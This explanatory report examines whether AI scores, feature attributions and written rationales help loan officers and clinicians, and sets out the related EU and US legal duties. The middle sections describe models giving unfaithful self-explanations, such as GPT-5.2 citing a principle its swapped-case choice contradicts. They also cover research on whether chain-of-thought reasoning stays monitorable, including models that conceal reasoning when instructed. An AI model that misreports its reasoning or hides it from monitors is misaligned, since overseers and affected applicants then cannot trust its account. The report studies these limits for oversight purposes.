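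Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 paired applications each and found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed between model generations. Only one model favoured White-coded names, and it also favoured male-coded ones. An employer that upgrades its model therefore can't rely on a bias test of the old one.

Effects of this size are also hard to detect in a small test. Suppose the lender adds a minority religion to its 200 files, and 12 decisions change in the applicants' favour and 5 against them. The net effect is 3.5 percentage points, close to the figure for Claude Sonnet 4. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven, so the lender would need many more files to draw a conclusion.

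### Evidence that self-explanations help

The cue test is designed to find failures. Mayne and colleagues instead tested whether a model's explanations of its own answers help an observer predict how it will answer similar cases. They gave 18 models short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and asked each for an answer and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted each model's answers to cases that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it.

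The explanations from all 18 models helped, raising the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also express the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% gains 10 of the 30 possible percentage points, or 33%. The measured shares ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the errors.

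Some of this help could come from any sensible account of the answer. To find out how much, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the share fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, so explanations from a model with no access to GPT-5's workings provided 88% of the benefit. For the other four families, the replacements provided between 91% and 95%. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the small but consistent remainder, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making. For a deployer, it also matters that most of an explanation's predictive value doesn't depend on the model reporting its own workings.

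In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

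Explanations were least useful on moral dilemmas of this kind, with a share of 6.0%, and most useful on diabetes cases, with 42.8%. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's sex, race or age did not make a badly misleading explanation more likely. Mayne and colleagues think most of the failures in their study reflect the difficulty of describing how a model weighs relevant facts, not an attempt to hide social bias. They used language models as observers, so the results don't show how much the explanations would help a loan officer.

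Other research tests a more specific claim, that a particular edit to the input would change the model's own answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to suggest such edits and then checked whether they worked. The success rate was 12 percentage points higher for each doubling in model size. A deployer can check such a claim by making the suggested edit and running the model again.

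### When the task needs the reasoning text

Reasoning text should also be more informative when the model can't do the task without it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that the text can help developers monitor models even if it is incomplete. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests treating the text as a scratchpad for memory and planning rather than as a narrative. If a model has to write down intermediate results to reach an answer, a reader can see them.

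Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting errors and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), and Young reports that the effect varied substantially between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors to see whether the model carries them forward or bypasses them.

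*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) hid hints inside problems, such as a multiplication or a logic puzzle, so that a model had to solve the problem before it could use the hint. A model that needs to write out its working to solve such a problem will reveal the hint in its reasoning text.

The eleven models in the study differed in which problems they had to write out their working to solve. Most needed written working for multiplications with many digits. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly did, scoring at most 0.12 on the study's measure of how necessary the working was, while GPT-5.5 scored between 0.44 and 0.56. Most of the models could solve the logic puzzles in one step, but GPT-OSS-120B and OLMo3-32B needed written reasoning for the harder ones. Unless instructed to conceal their reasoning, the models tended to write it out even when they didn't need to.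 This is encouraging, but further training could change it.

A loan decision may contain both kinds of task. Adding up an applicant's repayments across several bank statements takes a series of steps, so the reasoning text may well show how the model reached the total. But the model may be able to judge whether the applicant is a good risk without writing anything, in which case the text could be a justification for a decision it would have reached anyway. Arcuschin and colleagues add that reasoning text can be necessary and still leave out some of the information the model used. In their loan example, the model could have needed the text to calculate the debt ratio, and religion could still have affected how much weight it gave that ratio.

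### What to infer and what to re-run

The officer can check two statements in the rationale for the loan applicant without knowing how the model works. The file shows whether the applicant missed a payment and uses most of her credit, and the lender's policy shows whether these are grounds for declining. If either statement is false, the officer has found a mistake, whatever caused the verdict.

The officer can also use the rationale as a rough guide to what the model would decide about similar applicants, though some rationales would lead her to predict the wrong decision. If the rationale cites the applicant's religion as a reason, the lender needs to investigate. The officer learns very little about whether religion affected the decision from a rationale that doesn't mention it.

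Other questions require new runs of the model:

| Question | What to run |
|---|---|
| Did the missed payment affect the decision? | The same file without the missed payment |
| Would paying down the card have led to approval? | The same file with a lower card balance |
| Did the manager's comment affect the decision? | The same file without the comment |
| Does religion affect the lender's decisions? | Many pairs of files that differ only in religion |

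For the first three questions, the lender should run both versions of the file several times, using the model version and settings that produced the original decision. Suppose the model declines the applicant in all ten runs with her current card balance and approves her in nine of ten with a lower one. The officer can then tell her that paying down the card would probably have got her the loan. If the model approves her in five of ten runs with the file unchanged, the original decline was partly due to chance, and no rationale for it can give a reason that would hold on the next run.

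## How each type changes people's decisions

A lender may know that its score is calibrated and its rationales are accurate without knowing whether either helps the loan officer. Researchers test this by having people decide similar cases with different displays. Their conclusions depend heavily on what they measure.

### More correct decisions, fewer errors caught

Suppose an AI system answers yes or no in 100 cases and is right in 80. Staff can accept or reject each answer, and rejecting a wrong answer always leads to the right decision. The deployer tries two displays.

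| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 76 | 80 |

With display B, staff make four more correct decisions but catch only 4 of the system's errors, down from 12. Display B makes them more willing to accept the system's answers, especially the wrong ones. Acceptance rises from 80% to 95% for right answers and from 40% to 80% for wrong ones. The system would also have got 80 cases right with nobody checking it, so having staff check it with display B doesn't increase the number of correct decisions.

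Whether display B is worth having depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose all 100 answers are recommendations to approve a loan, and the lender gains 600 on a repaid loan and loses 4,400 on a default, as before. With display A, the lender makes 64 good loans and 8 bad ones, and earns 3,200 overall. With display B, it makes 76 good loans and 16 bad ones, and loses 24,800.

Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires both the share of right outputs that people accept and the share of wrong outputs that they reject. Researchers don't all use the term this way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) counts every correct final decision as appropriate reliance, so it would rate display B above display A, although it also reports the two shares separately. *The human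 factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues) defines appropriate reliance as following the model when its estimate is better than the person's own and not following it when it is worse.

### Weight of advice, trust and confidence

When the output is a number, people can accept part of it. Researchers often measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

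Suppose the loan officer first puts the applicant's risk at 10%, then sees the model's 18% and settles on 16%. She has moved 6 points out of a possible 8, so the weight of advice is 0.75. It would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate and 1 if she had adopted the model's. A negative value would mean that she had moved away from the model's estimate, and a value above 1 that she had gone past it. (If her first estimate had been 18%, the formula would have no answer.)

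The weight of advice measures how far the advice moved her estimate, but not whether it moved it closer to the truth. If a data error had doubled the score and the true risk was 9%, her error would have grown from 1 percentage point to 7, and the weight would still have been 0.75.

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, and it can fall even as people follow the system more. Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, asked 121 telehealth providers to diagnose throat infections from smartphone photographs and a list of symptoms. The providers first used the Centor score, a standard clinical checklist, and then received an AI prediction with accuracy figures, feature contributions or similar cases. They agreed with the AI more often than with the checklist and diagnosed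 more accurately, but they reported trusting the AI less and asked for more confirmatory tests. A hospital that measured only trust might have rejected the AI despite the gain in accuracy.

The researchers set the AI's outputs by hand and made all of them correct, so the experiment can't show whether the providers would have noticed a mistake. It also can't show what the explanations contributed, because everyone who saw the AI's prediction also saw some kind of supporting information.

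Advice may change what people are inclined to do without changing what they decide. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study in which British general practitioners used QCancer, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Their inclination to refer a patient changed 26% of the time, but their decision changed only 3% of the time.

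### What the prediction does by itself

To learn what an explanation adds, researchers need to compare decisions made with a prediction and its explanation to decisions made with the same prediction alone. At the online merchant in Amarasinghe and colleagues' fraud study, for example, a full test would have analysts review some payments with only the transaction data, some with the risk score as well, and some with both the score and attributions. If the merchant compared only the first and last groups, it would credit the attributions with any effect of the score.

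Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate from ultrasound images how many days into a pregnancy each scan was taken. They judged 65 images unaided first, then 65 with a model's estimate, and finally 65 with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of the image next to similar parts of images from the training data, much as a clinician might say that a foetus looks like a 30-week one she has seen before.

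*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the same three stages with 27 people who solved abstract visual puzzles. The explanation was either text written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the puzzle that influenced the prediction.

| | Unaided | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
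| Clinicians' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Puzzle solvers' accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Puzzle solvers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

In both studies, the prediction produced a clear improvement, and adding the explanation produced no significant further improvement. Confidence rose significantly with the explanation, though only slightly among the clinicians. Lukassen and colleagues saw hints of the same pattern in their experiments with language models as judges.

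Ten clinicians are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and since all of them went through the stages of the study in the same order, practice may account for some of the gains. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates. Clinicians aren't trained to judge the stage of a pregnancy by eye, so it isn't surprising that they needed help.

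Showing the system's confidence may work differently from giving reasons. In a second puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 people into five groups and gave each person ten hard puzzles, of which the AI answered six correctly. The group without the AI got 24.6% right, and the four groups with it got 53.5% to 60.5%. The differences among those four groups were not significant.

People may have reached these results in different ways, though. Those who saw the probability of each possible answer accepted 75.8% of the AI's right answers and corrected 37.5% of its wrong ones. Those who read a language model's explanation accepted 84.2% and corrected 16.2%. With 20 people in each group, the difference in corrections narrowly missed statistical significance.

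Cohen and colleagues also calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the AI had decided the puzzles on which one answer was clearly more probable than the next, and people had decided the rest. That is higher than for any group that decided every case itself. The calculation used answers already collected, so the arrangement still needs to be tested on new people. But it suggests that a score may do more good when it is used to choose which cases people decide than when people see it while deciding.

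A certainty figure can also sway people when it is uninformative. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' (2026) *Show me the evidence*, 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. The researchers chose the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were right no more often than low-certainty ones. Participants used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the others. They could not tell that the figure was uninformative, and a loan officer who sees "82% confident" usually can't tell either.

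### Feature attributions with and without a written interpretation

Two medical experiments reached different conclusions about whether attributions influence doctors.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor decided 16 cases, some with no advice, some with the doses that other doctors had chosen, some with an AI's suggested doses, and some with the AI's doses and a simple chart of feature importance.

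The AI's suggestion alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour from what doctors prescribed without advice, and the suggestion with the chart shifted it by 85 ml per hour. The two shifts were the same for the vasopressor. So the chart had no visible effect beyond that of the suggestion, and several doctors said the features it listed didn't seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues add that the suggestion may already have persuaded everyone who could be persuaded. Because there is no agreed right dose for such patients, the study can't show whether any of these shifts were improvements.

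*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) comes closest to comparing the three displays a loan officer might see. In the study, 63 surgeons and physicians with experience prescribing blood products before surgery decided on a case, saw the system's advice, and then decided again. They did this for six cases with each of three displays: the result only, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with a SHAP chart and a written clinical interpretation. The researchers varied the order to balance out practice effects.

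| Average | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | about 0.50 | about 0.61 | about 0.73 |
| Trust score | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The clinicians moved about half of the way towards the result when they saw it alone, and nearly three-quarters of the way when they also had the chart and the written interpretation. The chart and the interpretation each contributed about half of the increase. The clinicians rated all three displays as about equally free of needless complexity.

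SHAP increased the advice's influence in this study, unlike the chart in the intensive-care study. One possible reason is that this study compared each clinician's decisions before and after the advice, which makes small effects easier to detect. The intensive-care study compared doses that different doctors chose for the same patient. The explanations and decisions also differed between the two studies.

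The study measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, none of which shows whether clinicians would have resisted wrong advice, so the table doesn't establish that the third display is the best one. Whether a weight of advice of 0.73 is better or worse than 0.50 depends on whether the advice is usually better than the clinician's first decision. The effect of the interpretation without the chart is also unknown, because the clinicians who read the interpretation always saw both.

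Rago and colleagues offer some evidence about why words might have such an effect. They showed members of the public and medical students explanations of QCancer's risk estimates. Some were SHAP charts. Others used a simpler method, which changes one feature at a time to a healthy value and records the change in risk. These were presented either as a chart or as a list of sentences.

Participants said they understood and trusted the simpler method more than SHAP. But when Rago and colleagues compared the two methods using charts for both, the advantage disappeared, and only explanations written as sentences outperformed the SHAP charts. They conclude that format often matters more than content.

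People can find such sentences clear and still misread them. One fictional patient had a cancer risk of 31.9%. According to the text, difficulty swallowing had increased this risk by 30.8%, her age by 28.7% and indigestion by 22.1%. With the three other features, the figures add up to about 108%. Each figure correctly describes what would happen if that one feature changed, but a reader who took them for shares of the risk would be confused. Rago and colleagues tested comprehension and trust, but didn't ask participants to make a medical decision.

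### When written reasons help

Mishra and colleagues provide some of the better evidence that a rationale can improve decisions. Their 240 participants looked at photographs and specifications of used cars and judged whether the asking prices were reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on each car and was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also read the model's short explanation of its verdict.

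The odds of a correct decision were about 16% higher with an explanation, or roughly three percentage points in accuracy. The evidence for this small benefit is borderline. The 95% confidence interval runs from no increase in the odds to a 33% increase, and the result is statistically significant only because the researchers had announced in advance that they would test for an improvement rather than a change in either direction.

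The benefit came from people accepting more of the AI's correct verdicts, 74.6% with an explanation compared with 69.9% without. The explanations didn't help people spot errors. People rejected 37.7% of the wrong verdicts with an explanation and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Average accuracy ranged from 61.8% in the group with the plainest display to 66.9% in the group with the fullest, below the AI's own 75%.

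The fullest display, shown to some participants, also included two further verdicts from the AI, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. These made people more likely to accept the overall verdict whether or not it was right, and the share of wrong verdicts that they rejected fell from 41.9% to 35.8%. The effect appeared when the two further verdicts agreed, even though the researchers had selected the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right. When the two disagreed, people's decisions hardly changed.

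A lender that shows a score, attributions and a rationale together could falsely reassure its loan officers. An officer might take them for three separate reasons to decline an application, although the attributions only divide the score among the input features and a language model may have written the rationale from the score and the attributions.

Cohen and colleagues found a much larger benefit with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The questions require deductions from a written set of rules. Eighty people answered ten questions each with help from ChatGPT-5, which answered six of the ten correctly.

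| Display | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, which is what a deployer would hope for from a rationale. They were the only group to do better than the AI by itself, at 60%. On the visual puzzles, by contrast, people who read the language model's explanations made the fewest corrections.

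Each group had only 20 people, and even the best group corrected no more than half of the errors. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and corrections, which looks like a copying error, so the strength of the evidence on corrections is uncertain. The advantage in overall accuracy is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance.

In the fact-checking experiment, written explanations did not measurably change how much people relied on the AI's verdict. Warren and colleagues gave one group of participants an explanation of the verdict and another an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. A third group saw only the verdict and the certainty figure. All participants could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on, and could either use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

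| | No explanation | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The small differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. The AI was right on half of the claims. If "more research" counts as the correct response to a wrong verdict, all three groups chose correctly 68% to 70% of the time.

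People who had an explanation were much less likely to open all the documents, presumably because the explanation had already summarised them. This did no visible harm, because the explanations were often adequate and people went back to the documents when something seemed wrong. One participant said the explanations sometimes exposed errors in the AI's logic. Overall, participants said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions and the explanations in 51.8%.

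The documents themselves could persuade participants. The researchers had removed the sources' names, so some participants looked for other signs of quality and gave more credit to documents with statistics.

DHInsights (2026), a health-technology publication, reports on an experiment in which primary-care doctors and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from photographs, some with text explanations written by a language model. According to its summary, adding an explanation to an AI recommendation may do more harm than good in some situations, because its mere presence can be too persuasive.

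### How often the AI is right

Some of the disagreement between these studies is simple arithmetic. Suppose an explanation contains no useful information but makes people accept an extra t percentage points of all answers, right and wrong alike. If the AI's accuracy is a, the accuracy of people's yes-or-no decisions changes by

t × (2a − 1)

because they gain t on the share a of cases where the AI is right and lose t on the share 1 − a where it is wrong. Here is the effect of 10 extra points of acceptance at the accuracy levels that three of the studies used:

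| Study | AI's accuracy | Change in people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Throat infections | 100% | +10 points |
| Used cars | 75% | +5 points |
| Fact-checking | 50% | 0 |

An explanation that only persuaded people would look excellent in the first study, fairly good in the second and useless in the third. The used-car results fit this pattern closely. Acceptance of right verdicts rose by 9.6 points from the plainest display to the fullest, acceptance of wrong ones rose by 8.4 points, and accuracy rose by 5.1 points. Mishra and colleagues also conclude that the displays made people agree more without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

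A deployer therefore can't assume that a gain in someone else's experiment will carry over to its own system. It needs the experiment's separate figures for right and wrong outputs, and it needs to know how often its own system is wrong in the cases that reach staff. Those cases may be much harder than average, as the payments with middling scores that reached the merchant's fraud analysts presumably were.

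How well people perform without help also matters. The puzzle solvers got about a quarter of the hard puzzles right alone, so almost any reason to follow an AI with 60% accuracy would have improved their results. Experienced staff who already match the system's accuracy have less to gain from following it and more from noticing its mistakes. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

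### Whether the reader can check the reasons

The arithmetic doesn't explain the LSAT result, since those participants became better at both accepting right answers and correcting wrong ones. A likely reason is that they could check the explanation. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the argument with the rules on the page and find any step that breaks one. An explanation of a visual puzzle is harder to check against the picture because it has to describe shapes and patterns in words. The fact-checkers could compare an explanation with the documents. The car buyers could look for the scratches that the AI mentioned, but they couldn't learn from the photographs what such a car usually sells for.

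This interpretation is based on a few studies that also differed in many other ways. For example, Cohen and colleagues used an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to explain the puzzles, and it may have written worse explanations than ChatGPT-5 did.

If the interpretation is right, the loan officer is in much the same position as the car buyers. She can check the missed payment and the credit use against the file, but she can't look up whether together they amount to an 18% risk. A rationale could help her catch a data error, such as a missed payment that belongs to another customer, or notice a circumstance missing from the model's data, such as a failed direct debit. It does little to help her judge whether the model weighed accurate facts correctly, but a fluent rationale may make her feel that she has judged this.

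### Experts and beginners

In the study of blood products, senior hospital doctors were the hardest to sway when they saw only the result. Their weight of advice was 0.34, compared with 0.51 for residents (doctors still in training) and 0.61 for fellows, who come between the two. With SHAP and the clinical interpretation, the weight was 0.73 for the senior doctors and the residents, and 0.77 for the fellows. The explanations had removed the senior doctors' extra caution, which is good only if that caution was unjustified.

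The increase also differed by specialty. Emergency doctors went from 0.43 to 0.83, while doctors in surgical departments went only from 0.48 to 0.58, an increase that could be due to chance. These subgroups were small, so the exact figures are unreliable.

In intensive care, Nagendran and colleagues found no clear relationship between how closely doctors followed the AI and either their years of experience or their attitude to AI. They also discuss a chest X-ray experiment in which explanations improved the accuracy of doctors who weren't specialists in reading such images, but not that of specialists.

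A deployer that relies on staff to catch an AI system's errors probably gets more protection from their knowledge of the subject than from the system's explanations. Nagendran and colleagues mention a study of 50 general practitioners, of whom only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In a radiology study they cite, specialists were considerably better than other doctors at rejecting poor advice, though it still misled some specialists. When researchers gave doctors deliberately bad recommendations about antidepressants, adding explanations didn't stop them from being misled.

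Individuals also react differently to explanations, which averages can hide. With explanations, one clinician in the ultrasound study went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to 98%, while another went from 97% to 69%. Two others agreed with it every time, with or without explanations. Some clinicians became more accurate and others became less accurate.

Nicolson and colleagues found that none of the characteristics they examined, including age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI, predicted who benefited. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them did tend to be those whose errors had shrunk. But asking staff may not be enough for a deployer, because among the 86 intensive-care doctors, ratings of the explanations' usefulness were unrelated to how closely the doctors followed the AI's advice.

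## Legal duties to interpret outputs and give reasons

Under EU law, the provider of a high-risk AI system must enable the deployer to interpret its output, so that a loan officer, for example, can understand a score well enough to use it. The organisation responsible for a decision has a separate duty to explain it to the affected person, such as an applicant who needs to know why the lender declined her. A provider's manual could fully meet the first duty without containing anything about that applicant's case.

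### What the provider must tell the deployer

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The European Commission's *Article 13*, an online copy of the current text, lists what the instructions for use must contain. The items that bear most on explanations are:

- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy the provider found in testing, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it
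- where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output
- when appropriate, its performance for particular groups and the specifications for its input data
- where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output
- the measures for human oversight, including technical ones that make outputs easier to interpret

Instructions for the loan model should therefore state which outcome the score predicts, over what period, and how well predictions matched outcomes in testing. They should also give the default rate among borrowers in the training data, 8%, because the score will overstate risk for a lender whose customers default half as often.

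Article 13 doesn't mention SHAP, LIME or any other explanation method. It requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", so a provider could comply without attributions if deployers could interpret the output some other way. The Act probably leaves the method open because it covers systems as different as credit models and medical devices, and no single method suits them all. Even if it named SHAP, providers could still explain the same output differently, since SHAP can attribute +0.09 or 0 to the applicant's missed payment depending on the reference. But this flexibility also lets a provider choose the display that looks most convincing, so the deployer has to ask for evidence that it is faithful.

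Providers don't have to comply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duty. *Article 13*, another online copy of the Act, gives the new dates. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, including hiring, public benefits and assessing people's creditworthiness. Annex III therefore covers the loan model, though its entry on credit excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The duty applies from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws, including the rules on medical devices.

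### What human oversight presupposes

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or ignore that output. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

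An explanation on the screen can supply only some of this. A loan officer who has to justify every override to her manager, but no acceptances, has little real authority, however well she understands the score. An explanation that makes an output easier to interpret may also make staff rely on that output more, as it did in the study of blood products. A provider that cites an explanation as an oversight measure should be able to show that people using the explanation still reject wrong outputs.

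### What affected people can ask for in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

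In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for lenders to avoid the rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an officer confirm every result. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it worked, but it withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people could be left without an explanation, because the agency would not have to give one and the bank would be unable to.

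That case concerned an outside agency, but the reasoning seems to apply to a lender's own score too. The lender in the worked example declines every applicant who scores 0.12 or higher, so an officer who merely confirms the result adds little. Records of how often and why officers depart from the score would be evidence of whether their involvement is real.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) clarified what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.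 If the controller claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

The words "actually applied" require a rationale to be faithful, not just plausible. A letter that gave the applicant's income as the reason would fail this requirement, even if it sounded sensible, because the model has no information about income.

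Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers significant decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of output from an Annex III system, except those used in critical infrastructure, when the affected person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, but Holistic AI's *Recital 171*, a copy of the Act's explanatory note on this right, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output. It adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The postponement of Articles 13 and 14 may not extend to Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

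For consumer loans, the most useful right may come from Article 18(8) of Directive 2023/2225, which applies through each member state's national law from 20 November 2026. It covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and request a review of the assessment and the decision.

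### Specific reasons under US Regulation B

US law requires less explanation of the model but is stricter about naming reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a creditor that declines an application to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Stating that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The rule applies whether a person, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision.

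Reason codes can meet this standard if they are true of the applicant. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) considers a bank that declined a mortgage because it couldn't tell whether the applicant's income would continue. Her current income was sufficient, so the stock phrase "insufficient income" would have been inaccurate. The column suggests wording such as "unable to determine continuation or stability of income". A lender makes a similar mistake if its software prints "income too low" for someone with an unusually high income.

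The official commentary on Regulation B allows more than one way of choosing reasons from a scoring system. The creditor can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. In the loan example, these comparisons put different reasons first. The approved applicants closest to the threshold score 0.10, and all of them have a missed payment but not high utilisation, so only high utilisation counts against the applicant in the first comparison. In the second, which uses all the borrowers in the training data, the missed payment comes first, at +0.064 against +0.036 for high utilisation. The commentary doesn't allow a creditor to leave out a principal reason, and the decline required both facts, so the safest notice lists both.

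A reason code can still leave an applicant with little understanding of the decision. The commentary doesn't require a creditor to explain how or why a factor counted against her, and Regulation B doesn't require it to say what change would have led to approval. A creditor could probably comply by listing "recent missed payment" and "high use of available credit", without telling her that paying down her card would have got her the loan.

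On 12 May 2025 the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), withdrew two circulars on creditors' use of complex models (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, a law firm's summary, describes the first, a 2022 circular under which creditors that used complex algorithms had to meet the same notice requirements as everyone else. In the second, the CFPB (2023) said that creditors using AI could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons didn't accurately or specifically identify the real ones.

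The withdrawal left the regulation in place, so US lenders still have the duty, but they now have less official help in applying it to complex models. NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), a summary by a consumer-law organisation, notes that the CFPB didn't question the content or conclusions of any of the guidance it withdrew. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

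The CFPB also amended Regulation B in April 2026. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists the core changes. One removes liability for neutral criteria that disadvantage a protected group, unless someone designed or applied them as a proxy for that purpose. None of the listed changes concerns the statement of reasons. In the earlier example of a model that used only the applicant's district, the lender would still have to name the district as a reason, but declining minority applicants six times as often would no longer be enough by itself for a claim under Regulation B. The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026 and face a court challenge, as the National Law Review's *Interagency Special Purpose Credit Program Statement Rescinded* reports.

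### The three explanations against each duty

None of the three explanations on the loan officer's screen meets all of these duties. The table shows what is missing from each.

| Duty | Score: 0.18 | Attributions: +0.09 and +0.05 | Rationale: both facts point to a risk above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the deployer interpret the output (AI Act, Articles 13 and 14) | Outcome, period, accuracy and limits | Method, reference and unit | Who or what wrote it, and from what information |
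| Explain the logic applied to her data (GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)) | How her data led to the result | Plain wording, and the effect of different data | How the model used the facts, and the effect of different data |
| Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | The reasons and the lender's rule | The lender's rule and any part staff played | Any mention of the model |
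| Explain the credit assessment and allow a review (Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8)) | The logic, the risks and the review | Plain wording, the risks and the review | The model's logic and risks, and the review |
| Give specific principal reasons (Regulation B) | The reasons | Reasons in words | Probably nothing |

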